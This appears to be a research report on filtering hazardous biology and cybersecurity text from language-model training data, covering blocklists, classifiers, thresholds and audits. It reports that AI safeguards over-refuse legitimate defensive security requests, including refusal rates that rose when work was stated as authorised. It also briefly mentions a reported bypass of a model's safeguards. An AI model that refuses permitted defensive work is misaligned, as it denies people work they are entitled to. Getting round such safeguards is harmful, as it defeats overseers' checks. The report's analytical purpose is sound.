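Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to compare their classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. For the harmless examples, the model answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions. For the harmful ones, a version of the model that does not refuse answered WMDP questions. The classifier that did best on these examples, with an F1 score of 0.96, did less well on real text. When the team used it as a second check on documents that another classifier had flagged, the model trained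 on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazard questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic documents differ too much from real pages.

Even labels from real experts help mainly with the kinds of document those experts saw. A classifier trained on specialists' labels to separate hazardous virology papers from harmless ones may still misclassify a 2020 sports page that mentions COVID-19.

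### Whether the loss falls on people or on professions

C4's filter wrongly removed text about gay people and text in minority dialects, which could demean those groups or make them less visible. A hazard filter's errors affect fields of work, and losing some virology papers from a corpus does not do this to virologists. The distinction seems right for much of what a hazard filter removes, but it is less convincing for text about diseases closely tied to particular groups of people.

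HIV is the clearest case. In many countries it has disproportionately affected gay and bisexual men, and its heaviest toll has been in southern and eastern Africa. HIV prevention advice uses sexual terms, which a list like C4's may catch, and viral terms, which a biology blocklist may catch. HIV research may also be caught, because viral vectors, which carry genes into cells, are one of the six topics in WMDP's biology questions, and gene therapy relies on a family of vectors derived from HIV. Other infectious diseases are also unevenly distributed. Chronic hepatitis B is most common in Africa and parts of Asia, and tropical diseases such as leishmaniasis mostly affect poor countries.

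A filter that removed text about these diseases could leave a model both medically weaker and less informed about the people who have them. The effect might even reach beyond medicine. Suppose that outbreak coverage made up 10% of the English web pages about one country and 1% of those about another. A filter that removed all such coverage would then cost the first country ten times as large a share of its pages as the second. (These percentages are invented.)

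No published study appears to have tested this hypothesis, and the closest evidence is anecdotal. Of twelve removed documents that O'Brien and colleagues print, one is a study of hepatitis B patients and another includes a popular article about deadly viruses, including HIV and Ebola. The hypothesis may be wrong, at least for HIV, because the virus is an unlikely weapon and a classifier trained on good labels should learn not to remove its clinical literature. An auditor could test the hypothesis by repeating the C4 audit's search for identity terms on a hazard filter, with country names added.

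### Cybersecurity as a separate case

Sorting biology documents may be possible, since many vaccine papers would be of little use to someone making a weapon. In cybersecurity, the same document often helps both defenders and attackers. Defenders can use a vulnerability report to learn what to patch, and attackers can use it to learn where to look. An analysis of an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) covers how the exploit works as well as how to block it, and penetration testers and criminals can use the same tool manual. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build exploits from public vulnerability reports, or even from seeing a security patch. It also cites the security community's long-held view that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers.

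False positives are hard to define when the same document can help both attackers and defenders. Removing a news story about COVID-19 and oil prices is a classification error, but a filter that removes a vulnerability report may have correctly classified it as useful to attackers, even though defenders lose it too. Better classifiers would not resolve this, because somebody has to decide which use matters more.

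The rules for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, show how far that decision can depend on the user. The company sorts requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. Developing malware is prohibited and taking it apart to see how it works is benign, though a detailed write-up of a piece of malware could teach a model something about both. Anthropic says legitimate high-risk dual-use work, such as an authorised attempt to break into a client's network, differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authority. A web page in a training corpus contains no information about who will later ask the model for its contents.

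No developer appears to have publicly described a filter that removes cyber text from pretraining data, or reported how much text such a filter removed. Neither Chen and colleagues nor O'Brien and colleagues targeted cyber text with their filters.

Some developers have held back cyber skills in other ways. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying that, while training Claude Opus 4.7, it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". It is unclear from the quotation whether this involved removing any text. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic deliberately avoided training that model on cyber tasks, as it had with Opus 4.8, but the model still improved substantially at them. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5, the company's specialist cyber model, at finding vulnerabilities but stayed far behind at exploiting them. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic attributes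 the model's cyber skill to gains in general capability.

Avoiding practice on cyber tasks doesn't remove security text from the training data, and Opus 5 may have read a great deal of it. The result still points to a problem for cyber filters. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work on precise facts that come from few documents. Finding a flaw in a program is closer to a general skill, which a model can learn from ordinary code. A filter could therefore remove the manuals and reports that defenders use while leaving much of the model's ability to find flaws. Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, which suggests that some attack skills may depend more on specialised material, but the gap could also have other causes.

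A developer might build a first cyber filter from the cybersecurity part of WMDP and its accompanying documents. Those documents came from keyword searches of GitHub, a code-sharing site. A classifier trained on them would learn from labels that vocabulary had already determined, so it would have the same weakness as a blocklist. Biology filters can also remove security text by accident. O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter removed a programmer's question about protecting commercial software from reverse engineering. One document is weak evidence, but "virus" has a meaning in both fields, and Rathi and Radford use it as their example of a word that only context can classify.

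#### Evidence from filters on use

The most plentiful evidence on cybersecurity comes from safeguards that block requests to a finished model. These safeguards remove nothing from the training data, so their error rates cannot be used to estimate how much a training-data filter would remove. The evidence does show how hard it is to separate attack from defence.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, counting vague or watered-down answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (tightening its settings against attack), 34.3% of those about analysing malware, and none of those about reading logs.

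Requests that contained attack vocabulary were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the others. Campbell and colleagues call the two groups semantically equivalent, but the students wrote the requests during real work, so the groups may also have differed in what they asked for. Judging by these percentages, only about one request in 20 contained attack vocabulary, and roughly seven in eight refusals were of requests without it.

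Attack words and statements of authorisation together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, but numerical representations of each request's overall meaning predicted them well. The models seem to have reacted to subject matter that resembled an attack, whatever the exact words. If classifiers for training data behave the same way, replacing a blocklist with a classifier would not be enough to protect defensive material.

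The models also refused more often when told that the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of the requests that included such a statement, but only 13.7% of the same tasks when Campbell and colleagues removed it. The models may have learned to associate these assurances with deceptive requests. A classifier for training data could similarly count a disclaimer at the top of a security tutorial as a sign that the tutorial is harmful, but nobody seems to have tested this.

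Newer safeguards use separate classifiers, and their developers openly acknowledge blocking too much. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. This margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. After the US government restricted the model over a reported way around its safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that the technique had only given access to routine defensive work, and that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

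Users noticed the margin immediately. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quotes a security researcher who complained that the model refused even to read a blog post. it-daily's *False Positives* reports that common software terms in a project's files could trigger a block or a switch to an older model. These complaints come without a count of total requests, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They are consistent with Anthropic's statement at the launch, quoted by CyberScoop, that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal".

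A developer can loosen a filter on use fairly quickly. Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, and it gives verified security professionals a version with fewer restrictions. A training-data filter affects every user of the model, and undoing it means more training. Security experts worried about this more permanent loss during the Fable 5 dispute, warning that companies afraid of punishment might strip out capabilities defenders already rely on, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes a post arguing that a developer could not remove the disputed capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches.

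Recognizing harmful material may also matter more in cybersecurity than in biology. A biology model that refuses every question about dangerous viruses does roughly what its developer wanted, but a security model has to tell a malicious script from an administrator's, or a break-in from a software update. These are distinctions within a field, and Rathi and Radford's filtered models did poorly at similar ones in medicine. If the same holds for code, a cyber filter would make models worse at detecting attacks, much as toxicity filters made them worse at detecting abuse.

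## Building a hazard filter: labels, method and threshold

To build a hazard filter, a developer needs examples of text to remove and text to keep. The two best-documented filters used different sources for these examples. O'Brien and colleagues started from biology papers that specialists had already sorted, while Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents that a language model wrote for the purpose. Both teams published in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues presented a revised version of their paper at a machine-learning conference in 2026, and it describes the same filters and removal rates.

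### The labelled examples

The sorted papers came with WMDP, whose makers collected two sets from PubMed, a database of biomedical research (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). The "forget" set of 24,453 papers includes those used to write the biology questions, and the "retain" set of 66,360 papers covers general biology. The names come from research on making a trained model forget things. The makers excluded from the retain set both the forget papers and any paper that matched keywords for the hazardous topics.

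The keyword rule presumably kept hazardous papers out of the harmless set, but it must also have excluded a lot of related material. A vaccine paper that names a dangerous virus would probably match a keyword, so it could be in the forget set or neither set, but not the retain set. A classifier trained only on these papers would have many examples of harmless cell biology and few of harmless virology. It could score well by separating virology from the rest of biology, without learning to tell dangerous virology from safe virology.

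Chen and colleagues' synthetic documents have a similar gap. The harmless ones answer questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models. Few of those answers are likely to resemble a specialist's discussion of a pathogen, the kind of text a hazard filter is most likely to remove by mistake.

WMDP's cybersecurity labels came from keyword searches but are a little better than that suggests. WMDP also had a language model, Mixtral, rate how far each passage was about offensive hacking, and kept only those rated 9 or higher. But some of the searches were for testing methods that defenders also use, and a rating of subject matter doesn't separate offensive from defensive use.

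The labelled documents also cover the test questions unevenly. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on making models forget, checked whether any word of at least seven letters from each correct answer appeared in those documents. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. A cybersecurity filter could therefore remove every document resembling the labelled ones and still leave much of the tested knowledge in the training data.

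O'Brien and colleagues recognised that a classifier trained almost entirely on scientific papers might do badly on the web, so they broadened the training set. They had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams. They added WMDP's documents on hacking, economics, physics, chemistry and law as examples of text to keep. They also had a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, label about 75,000 web pages, all flagged by their blocklist.

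| Source of training documents | To remove | To keep |
|---|---|---|
| Documents supplied with WMDP | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewritten versions | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The web pages are the most useful addition because they include harmless text that shares vocabulary with the target. However, their labels are biased towards removal, because Llama was instructed to count borderline documents as targets and to be inclined to do the same with technical text about COVID. A report on a vaccine trial could easily have been labelled for removal. If so, a test against those labels would not count it as an error when a classifier removed similar reports.

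### The blocklist

O'Brien and colleagues built the blocklist from the 15,231 forget papers in the training set. They prompted Llama to list technical terms from each paper that would be rare outside scientific writing, leaving out words that the pandemic had made common. Llama then kept only the terms it classified as relevant to biological risk on their own. Finally, the team kept a term only if forget papers made up at least 40% of its occurrences across the two sets of papers, which left 6,178 terms.

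The 40% rule lets in terms that appear more often in harmless papers than in hazardous ones. It also depends on which harmless papers the team had. The retain set lacked much of virology, so an everyday virology term could seem distinctive of hazardous work. A random sample of 100 terms in the paper includes names of common laboratory supplies and ordinary parts of the immune system, as well as the plural of a word that the team had told Llama to leave out.

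The strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of the terms. It removed 8.42% of the 410 million web documents in the main stage of training, or about 34.5 million, and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. C4's blocklist, which needed only one match, removed about 7.6% of C4's documents. The comparison is rough because the corpora differ, but a list of specialised biology terms can evidently remove as much of the web as a list of obscenities.

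The biology blocklist had 98% recall and 58% precision on held-out documents supplied with WMDP and rewritten versions of them. When the team added web pages labelled by Llama to the test, recall stayed the same but precision fell to 44%.

The recall figure applies mainly to scientific writing. Three-quarters of the targets in the first test were rewritten papers, and the instructions for turning papers into articles and lectures were to keep all the technical terms. The blocklist might well miss a web page that explained the same material in everyday words. Adding the Llama-labelled pages could not reveal such misses, because the blocklist had already flagged all of those pages.

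### What the blocklist's precision might be on the web

A precision of 44% sounds tolerable, but it comes from a test set in which targets were common. The larger test set held 30,330 documents, of which 10,809, or 36%, were targets. The false-positive rate follows from the published figures:

- With a recall of 98.2%, the blocklist flagged about 10,600 targets.
- With a precision of 44%, those 10,600 were 44% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 24,100 documents.
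- The other 13,500 were legitimate. The test set held 19,521 legitimate documents, so the false-positive rate was about 69%.

This rate can't be applied to the web, because the legitimate documents were unusually hard for the blocklist to classify. About a third of them were the web pages labelled by Llama. The blocklist had already flagged all of those pages, so it was bound to be wrong about every harmless one. Most of the other legitimate documents were biology papers or rewrites of them. If the blocklist had a 69% false-positive rate on the web, it would have removed more than two-thirds of the corpus.

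The share of the corpus that the blocklist removed is a better starting point. Suppose 0.5% of the web documents were targets and recall stayed at 98%. Correct removals would then make up 0.49% of the corpus. Since the blocklist removed 8.42% in total, its precision would be 0.49 / 8.42, or about 6%. Around 32 million of the 34.5 million removed documents would have been legitimate.

The 0.5% is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it:

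| Assumed share of targets in the corpus | Implied precision of the blocklist |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 6% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 2% | 23% |

Llama's labels hint at which row is closest. Across the training, validation and test sets, it labelled 8,538 of the 74,865 flagged web pages as targets, or 11%. If those pages were typical of what the blocklist flagged, its precision on the web was about 11%, and about 1% of web documents were targets. (These estimates are calculated from the published counts; the paper doesn't report them.) But Llama's instructions favoured the target label, and the definition of a target was broad. The precision would be far lower if only text that would materially help someone build a weapon counted.

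### Adding a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model suited to classifying text, to review the documents that the blocklist flagged. The model can read up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so they split longer documents into chunks and removed a document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

This again makes the filter more likely to remove long documents. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors were independent, the filter would remove 1% of harmless one-chunk articles but 12% of harmless books with 13 chunks. Errors within one book are probably correlated, which would lower the 12% figure. Averaging the scores would remove fewer long documents, but it could also miss a short hazardous passage in a long, otherwise harmless text.

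The team trained models on several versions of the corpus. These three show how much the classifier and its threshold matter:

| Filter | Removed in the main stage | Removed in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: blocklist alone throughout | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Weak: blocklist alone, then blocklist and classifier (threshold 0.0105) in the final stage | 8.42% | 4.96% |
| Extra weak: blocklist and classifier (threshold 0.5) throughout | 0.94% | 2.02% |

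With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier cleared about 89% of the web documents that the blocklist had flagged, or some 31 million. Assuming again that 0.5% of documents were targets, at least 93% of the cleared documents were harmless. Even if the classifier had cleared every target by mistake, targets would make up only 0.49 of the 7.48 percentage points it returned to the corpus.

The precision of the remaining 0.94% is less clear. On the same assumption, it could be anywhere from zero to 52%, depending on how many targets the classifier cleared. The classifier removed about 11% of the flagged web documents, which matches the share that Llama counted as targets, but this is weak confirmation because the classifier learned partly from Llama's labels. Neither this calculation nor the one for the blocklist measures true precision on the corpus. For that, someone would have to label a random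 sample of the removed documents.

The threshold also had a large effect. In the final stage, raising it from 0.0105 to 0.5 would have spared about 2.6 million of 89 million documents.

Saving computation is a weak reason to skip the classifier. Building the whole two-step filter and running it on both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and about half of that went on writing the synthetic training documents. A stronger reason to use the blocklist alone is that it lowered the model's score on hazardous questions slightly more than the two-step filter did.

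### Why the best-scoring classifier did not make the best filter

Chen and colleagues compared what they count as six classification methods, which fall into five families.

| Family | How it scores a document | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model trained on labelled harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier, in two versions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares the document with written rules about harmful content | High |
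| Holdout loss | Compares how well two models predict the text, one of them specialised in hazardous material | High |
| FastText | A simple trained model that uses single words and pairs of words | Low |
| Named-entity match | Measures how densely listed names occur | Lowest |

Holdout loss compares how well a specialised model and an ordinary model predict a document. If the specialised model does much better, the document probably resembles the hazardous text that model was trained on. The method therefore needs a collection of hazardous documents, but not a written definition of what makes them hazardous.

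The team ranked the methods by F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist has 98% recall but only 44% precision, so its F1 is 0.61. On the synthetic documents, the best prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned classifier 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier for the full scan and tried the prompted one as a second check.

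That second check was the one that failed to lower the trained model's hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest a possible reason besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents. Harm may be too nuanced to specify in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. Because a second check like this can only clear documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably cleared many that taught the trained model hazardous knowledge.

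The test may also have favoured the prompted classifier, because versions of its underlying model had written the text it was classifying. The documents were also easier to sort than most web pages, because the harmless and harmful ones were based on exam questions in very different subjects.

Even a realistic F1 score would mean little without knowing what share of the test documents are targets. A classifier with 96% recall and a 4% false-positive rate has a precision of 96% and an F1 of 0.96 if half of the test documents are targets. If 0.5% are targets, the same classifier's precision falls to 11% and its F1 to 0.19. A lead of 0.02 in F1 on a balanced test is therefore almost useless for predicting which of two classifiers would remove less legitimate text from web data.

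A developer should therefore validate a filter on documents from the corpus it will run on. Measuring precision this way takes a manageable amount of labeling. If reviewers label 1,000 randomly chosen documents that the filter removed, the 95% margin of error is at most about three percentage points. Minder and colleagues checked their safety classifier by having a language model re-grade about 2,000 flagged documents. They found very low precision in the most severe class, and that 98% of the documents sampled from the next class down and 85% from the one below that deserved a lower score.

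Measuring recall requires a different sample, because a random draw from the web would contain too few targets. *CRC-Screen* (2026), a paper on screening DNA orders for hazards, used a data set of 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins. Hazards make up far less than 1% of real orders, so a realistic mix would have left too few for calibration. At a rate of 0.5%, finding 200 hazards would take about 40,000 samples.

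Enriching a test set with targets in this way is reasonable if the developer doesn't take precision directly from the results. The developer can instead measure recall on the targets and the false-positive rate on the legitimate documents, then calculate precision for a realistic share of targets. But the legitimate documents must be a representative sample of the corpus, and those in O'Brien and colleagues' test were not.

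### Choosing the threshold

The teams chose their thresholds in different ways. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage. Rathi and Radford, whose filter removes individual tokens, mostly used the threshold that gave the highest F1 on held-out web text. Chen and colleagues compared models trained on data filtered at different thresholds and selected 0.939, which reduced hazardous knowledge without significantly lowering scores on other tests.

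Maximising F1 has the advantage of using real text, but it weights a missed target and a false removal equally. Most people would consider a missed document on weaponising a virus worse than a lost paper on vaccines, and the threshold should depend on how much worse.

#### The cost rule

The standard way to take costs into account comes from decision theory, and Elkan (2001) set it out for classifiers in general in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Suppose a document has probability p of being a target. Let M be the cost of missing a target and F the cost of removing a legitimate document, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing.

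- Keeping the document has an expected cost of p × M.
- Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F.

Removal is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M). Writing R for M / F, the number of false removals that are as bad as one miss, gives

remove the document if p > 1 / (1 + R)

If the two errors are equally bad, R is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The threshold falls to 0.1 if a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful removal, and to 0.001 if it is 999 times as bad. A developer who considers misses much worse than wrongful removals should therefore remove many documents that are probably harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

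The weak filter's threshold of 0.0105 corresponds to an R of about 94. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities, O'Brien and colleagues would have been treating one missed document as being as bad as 94 false removals. They didn't choose the threshold this way, but it fits their stated preference for over-filtering. In a blog post on the work, they write that their results moved them towards seeing under-filtering as the more common concern, because removing so much text did little harm on most benchmarks. In effect, they are saying that F is small, but general benchmarks are a poor measure of what a virologist loses.

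The blocklist has a precision of 6%, so it removes about 16 legitimate documents for each target. By the same reasoning, removing everything it flags is better than removing nothing if R is above 16. Anyone who accepts an R of 94 should therefore prefer the blocklist to no filter. A classifier might still be better, if it removes nearly as many targets and far fewer legitimate documents.

#### Scores that are not probabilities

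The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of documents scored 0.3, for example, are targets. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a threshold set by cost does not guarantee error rates when scores are poorly calibrated or overconfident.

Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.939 probably corresponds to a much lower probability, because their classifier's scores seem to be too high. Taken as a probability, 0.939 would imply an R of about 0.065, which would make one false removal as bad as 15 missed documents on weapons. A team trying to keep such knowledge out of its models is unlikely to believe that. Comparing 0.939 with a threshold of 0.0105 doesn't show which filter is stricter, because the two numbers come from different classifiers with unknown calibration.

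A classifier's scores can also be calibrated for one collection of documents and wrong for another. Elkan proved a formula for the correction when only the share of targets changes. In terms of odds, which are p / (1 − p), it comes to

new odds of the document = old odds of the document × (new odds of a target / old odds of a target)

where the odds of a target come from its share in each collection. In the classifier's training set, 34% of the documents were targets. Among flagged web pages, Llama's labels suggest about 11%. A score of 0.0105 that was accurate for the training set would then correspond to a probability of only about 0.26% on flagged web pages, and the implied R would rise from 94 to about 380.

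This second figure is no more reliable than the first. The formula assumes that targets and non-targets each look the same in both collections. But the training set mixed papers, rewritten papers and web pages, and the classifier may have learned that targets are rarer among web pages. The calculation does show that an assumption about the data can change the implied value of R fourfold, even if nobody changes their view of how bad each kind of error is.

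According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a classifier used at a single threshold needs to be calibrated only at that threshold, even if its scores are wildly unreliable elsewhere. A developer could therefore label documents that score close to 0.0105 and check whether about one in 95 is a target. If they were all harmless, the threshold would be too low for the intended R. The check would be rough, because a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten targets. The developer would also need to repeat it after changing R, because the threshold would move to a different range of scores.

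Documents near the threshold could also go to a more careful reviewer. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* criticises traditional methods for forcing a decision on every case. The 2.6 million documents that scored between 0.0105 and 0.5 in O'Brien and colleagues' final stage are too many for experts to read, but a larger model could review them. Chen and colleagues' experience suggests testing that model on real documents first.

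#### What the costs leave out

The simple rule assumes that removing a true target does no harm. This is doubtful for dual-use text, because defenders lose a vulnerability report whether or not attackers would have used it. Elkan's general formula allows for a loss in every outcome. If removing a document causes a loss of F whether or not it is a true target, removal is better only when p × M is greater than F, so the threshold becomes 1 / R.

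With an R of 94, this correction changes almost nothing, but when M and F are close, it can reverse the decision. Suppose a report would do as much good for defenders as harm in the hands of attackers, so that R is 1. The simple rule would remove the report if it were more than 50% likely to be a target. The corrected rule would never remove it, even if the classifier were certain. Cyber filters have this problem, and better classifiers don't solve it, because they make p more accurate but don't help with R.

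The best threshold also depends on what happens to flagged documents, because this affects how much harm the classifier's errors do. Minder and colleagues could use a threshold that favoured coverage because their false positives did little harm. Glarou and Jaggi, by contrast, train a model to suppress a subject as well as filtering it out, and they note that classifier errors affect both steps. Wrongly flagging a harmless document could then do more damage than just removing it, since training would push the model away from what the document teaches. They did not vary the quality of their classifier to measure this effect.

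The harm done by an error also depends on what else is in the corpus. If ten documents contain the same hazardous method, missing one may undo most of the benefit of removing the other nine. If only one document contains it, a single removal could be enough. Likewise, losing one of a thousand similar vaccine papers does almost no harm, but losing the only good account of a rare disease might do a lot. The cost rule ignores this because it treats each document separately. Training models at several thresholds, as Chen and colleagues did, captures the combined effect, but it is expensive and reveals only the losses that the developer thought to test for.

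## Examining the documents a filter discarded

Choosing any threshold involves some guessing about what the filter will remove. Reading the discarded documents can replace some of those guesses with evidence, but developers rarely publish what they find. The most detailed public account for a hazard filter seems to be an appendix in which O'Brien and colleagues describe text that their biology filter removed from the final stage of training. They read several randomly chosen documents from each source and reproduced twelve.

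The weak filter, the milder of the two main filters, discarded all twelve documents. Its classifier cleared about 47% of the documents that the blocklist had flagged in that stage, but not these twelve.

### What the biology filter removed

| Source | Documents in the final stage | What O'Brien and colleagues saw in the discard | Printed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scholar (research papers) | 31.1 million | Mostly biomedical, public-health and virology papers | A review of infection as a cause of Crohn's disease; a study of hepatitis B patients |
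| Web pages | 20.5 million | Scientific papers, and many false positives about COVID-19 and its economic effects | A news item on transplant rejection in mice; an oil-price report |
| Wikipedia | 6.2 million | Pages on drugs and antimicrobial resistance, and false positives about pandemics | A cancelled basketball tournament; combination antibiotics |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 2.5 million | Mostly false positives | A question about gene sequencing; one about protecting .NET code |
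| Flan (exercises for language models) | 28.6 million | Some false positives, perhaps because of translation exercises | A translation into French; a summary of an article on deadly viruses |
| Camel (science questions and answers) | 0.06 million | Mostly biology related to the target | Answers about prostate cancer and about improving amoxicillin |

Four of the twelve are not about biology. The Wikipedia page is about a college basketball tournament that organisers called off after one day because of COVID-19. The web page reports that oil prices had steadied despite the Omicron variant. The .NET question is about making commercial software harder to reverse-engineer. The translation exercise has three unrelated sentences, one of them about drought monitoring. The exercise also mentions vector graphics, and "vector" could have triggered the filter because it has a second meaning in virology,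 but the paper doesn't report which terms matched.

The other eight concern biology or medicine, and none explains how to make, alter or spread a pathogen. Whether discarding them was an error depends on how a target is defined. O'Brien and colleagues defined it broadly, counting Wikipedia pages on drugs and even on dead people as likely targets. A gastroenterologist would presumably consider the review of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, a loss.

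The team did not measure accuracy on the real corpus, but they write that their filters "likely have high false-positive rates". They probably mean that many of the discarded documents were legitimate, because the blocklist's false-positive rate on web pages, as this report uses the term, was at most about 8% or 9%.

Most of the removed documents were research papers. The weak filter removed about 4.4 million documents in this stage, so it removed at most about 14% of the Semantic Scholar papers. The strong and weak filters mostly gave the same result for papers and web pages but often differed on StackExchange posts, because the classifier cleared many of the posts that the blocklist flagged. It cleared relatively few of the flagged papers.

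This agreement on papers could mean that the blocklist was usually right about them. But the classifier's harmless examples included little virology, so it may have learned the blocklist's mistake of treating virology as hazardous. Someone who knows the field would have to read the papers to tell which explanation is right.

The translation exercises point to another weakness of the classifier, which O'Brien and colleagues trained only on English text. They suggest that this may explain some of the errors in Flan, which supplied about a third of the documents in this stage. A classifier's scores are unreliable on a language absent from its training data, and the threshold of 0.0105 is so low that the filter would remove a French sentence that scored 0.02.

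The appendix supports one of the predictions from C4, that a hazard filter will also remove non-technical text that only mentions its subject. The filter even removed the .NET question, which doesn't mention the subject at all. The evidence on adjacent material is weaker, because the examples show that the filter removed some ordinary medical research but not how often it did so.

### Anthropic's check of its own filter

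Chen and colleagues report in one sentence that they reviewed samples the classifier had flagged and found that these matched the information they wanted to remove. They give no sample size or error rate, and don't say who reviewed the samples.

If the team read 20 documents and all of them matched, the 95% confidence interval for precision would still extend down to 84%, compared with 96% if they read 100 and all matched.

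Even 84% precision would be impressive for a target this rare. If 0.5% of the corpus were hazardous and the classifier caught 95% of that, it could wrongly remove no more than about one legitimate document in 1,100 to reach 84%. Chen and colleagues' high threshold may have achieved this. They may instead have read the highest-scoring documents, which would be the clearest cases, or readers who knew the classifier had flagged a document may have tended to agree with it.

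### Sampling the discard

A developer has to plan an audit before running the filter, because a filter that deletes documents leaves nothing to examine. The developer should store each removed document with its source, language, length, score and any blocklist terms it matched. If the classifier read the document in chunks, the record should also include the highest-scoring chunk.

Counting the reasons for removal is an easy first step. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a blocklist for removing text in which AI or other non-human intelligences come into conflict with humans. The developers wanted it to catch all 230 of their labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. When they counted the reasons, they found that most flagged documents had mentioned an intelligent entity in a negative tone, and that the list also caught writing on software, biology, ecology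 and military affairs. A filter can meet both goals even if very little of what it removes is the text it targets, so checking those goals alone would not have revealed what else the list caught.

Next, the auditor draws a sample for people to read. A simple random sample of the documents that O'Brien and colleagues' filter discarded would be mostly research papers, with few StackExchange posts. The auditor can avoid this by sampling separately from each source, and within sources by language and document length. To calculate overall precision, the auditor then weights each group's precision by its share of the discarded documents.

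For a simple random sample of n documents with precision p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Reading 400 discarded documents could show whether the biology blocklist's precision on the web is nearer to the 44% from its test set or to the 6% implied if one document in 200 were a target. At a precision of 44%, the margin of error would be about five percentage points at 95% confidence. At 6%, the interval would run from about 4% to 9%. The reading would take one person about 33 hours at five minutes a document.

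Much smaller samples give very imprecise estimates. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested whether the filters for well-known corpora catch text made to sabotage AI training. All ten documents in one group passed, but the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from 72% to 100%. In another group, 70% of the documents were defective before filtering, compared with 85% of the 27 that survived. The filter seems to have raised the defective share, but the interval for the 85% figure runs from 68% to 94%, which includes 70%. By the same method, if a random sample of twelve discarded documents contained no hazardous ones, up to 24% of all the discarded documents could still be hazardous. The twelve that O'Brien and colleagues printed are even weaker evidence, because they include two from each source regardless of its size.

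### Labelling without knowing the score

Experts should label the documents without seeing the classifier's score or knowing which documents the filter removed. The auditor therefore has to mix in some that the filter kept.

*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) used this design to check a language model that had sorted research abstracts into biology and other subjects. Three authors labelled 150 abstracts that the model had accepted and 150 that it had rejected, without seeing its decisions. They agreed with 142 of the acceptances, a precision of 95%. Among the rejected abstracts they found 16 about biology, which implies that about 1,700 of the 15,651 abstracts the model rejected were about biology. The 95% interval, calculated from the published counts, is about 1,000 to 2,600.

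It takes no expertise to see that a page about a basketball tournament is not a guide to weapons. A general reader could clear such cases first and leave documents like the hepatitis study to specialists. That reader could have handled a third of O'Brien and colleagues' examples.

The auditor also has to specify whether each label applies to a passage or to the whole document. If a textbook contains one hazardous paragraph among 500 harmless pages, removing the book could count as correct or as a large loss. Two experts who make different assumptions about what they are labelling will disagree even if they judge the paragraph the same way. Labelling the highest-scoring chunk and the whole document separately avoids this.

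### Looking for what the filter missed

Reading 150 rejected documents worked for biology abstracts because one in nine was a miss. A hazard filter's misses are far rarer, so even a large random sample could contain none while many remain in the training data. If a reader finds no hazardous documents in a random sample of n kept documents, the 95% upper limit on their share is about 3/n, or 0.1% for a sample of 3,000. The biology blocklist left about 375 million documents in the main stage of training, so a 0.1% limit would still allow up to 375,000 misses.

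Auditors can find misses more efficiently by reading documents where misses are likely, such as those that the blocklist flagged and the classifier cleared, especially those with scores just below the threshold. Hazardous text that contains no listed terms is harder to find. To look for it, an auditor could rank the kept documents by their similarity to known targets and read the most similar ones. This can reveal misses, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are, because these documents are not a random sample.

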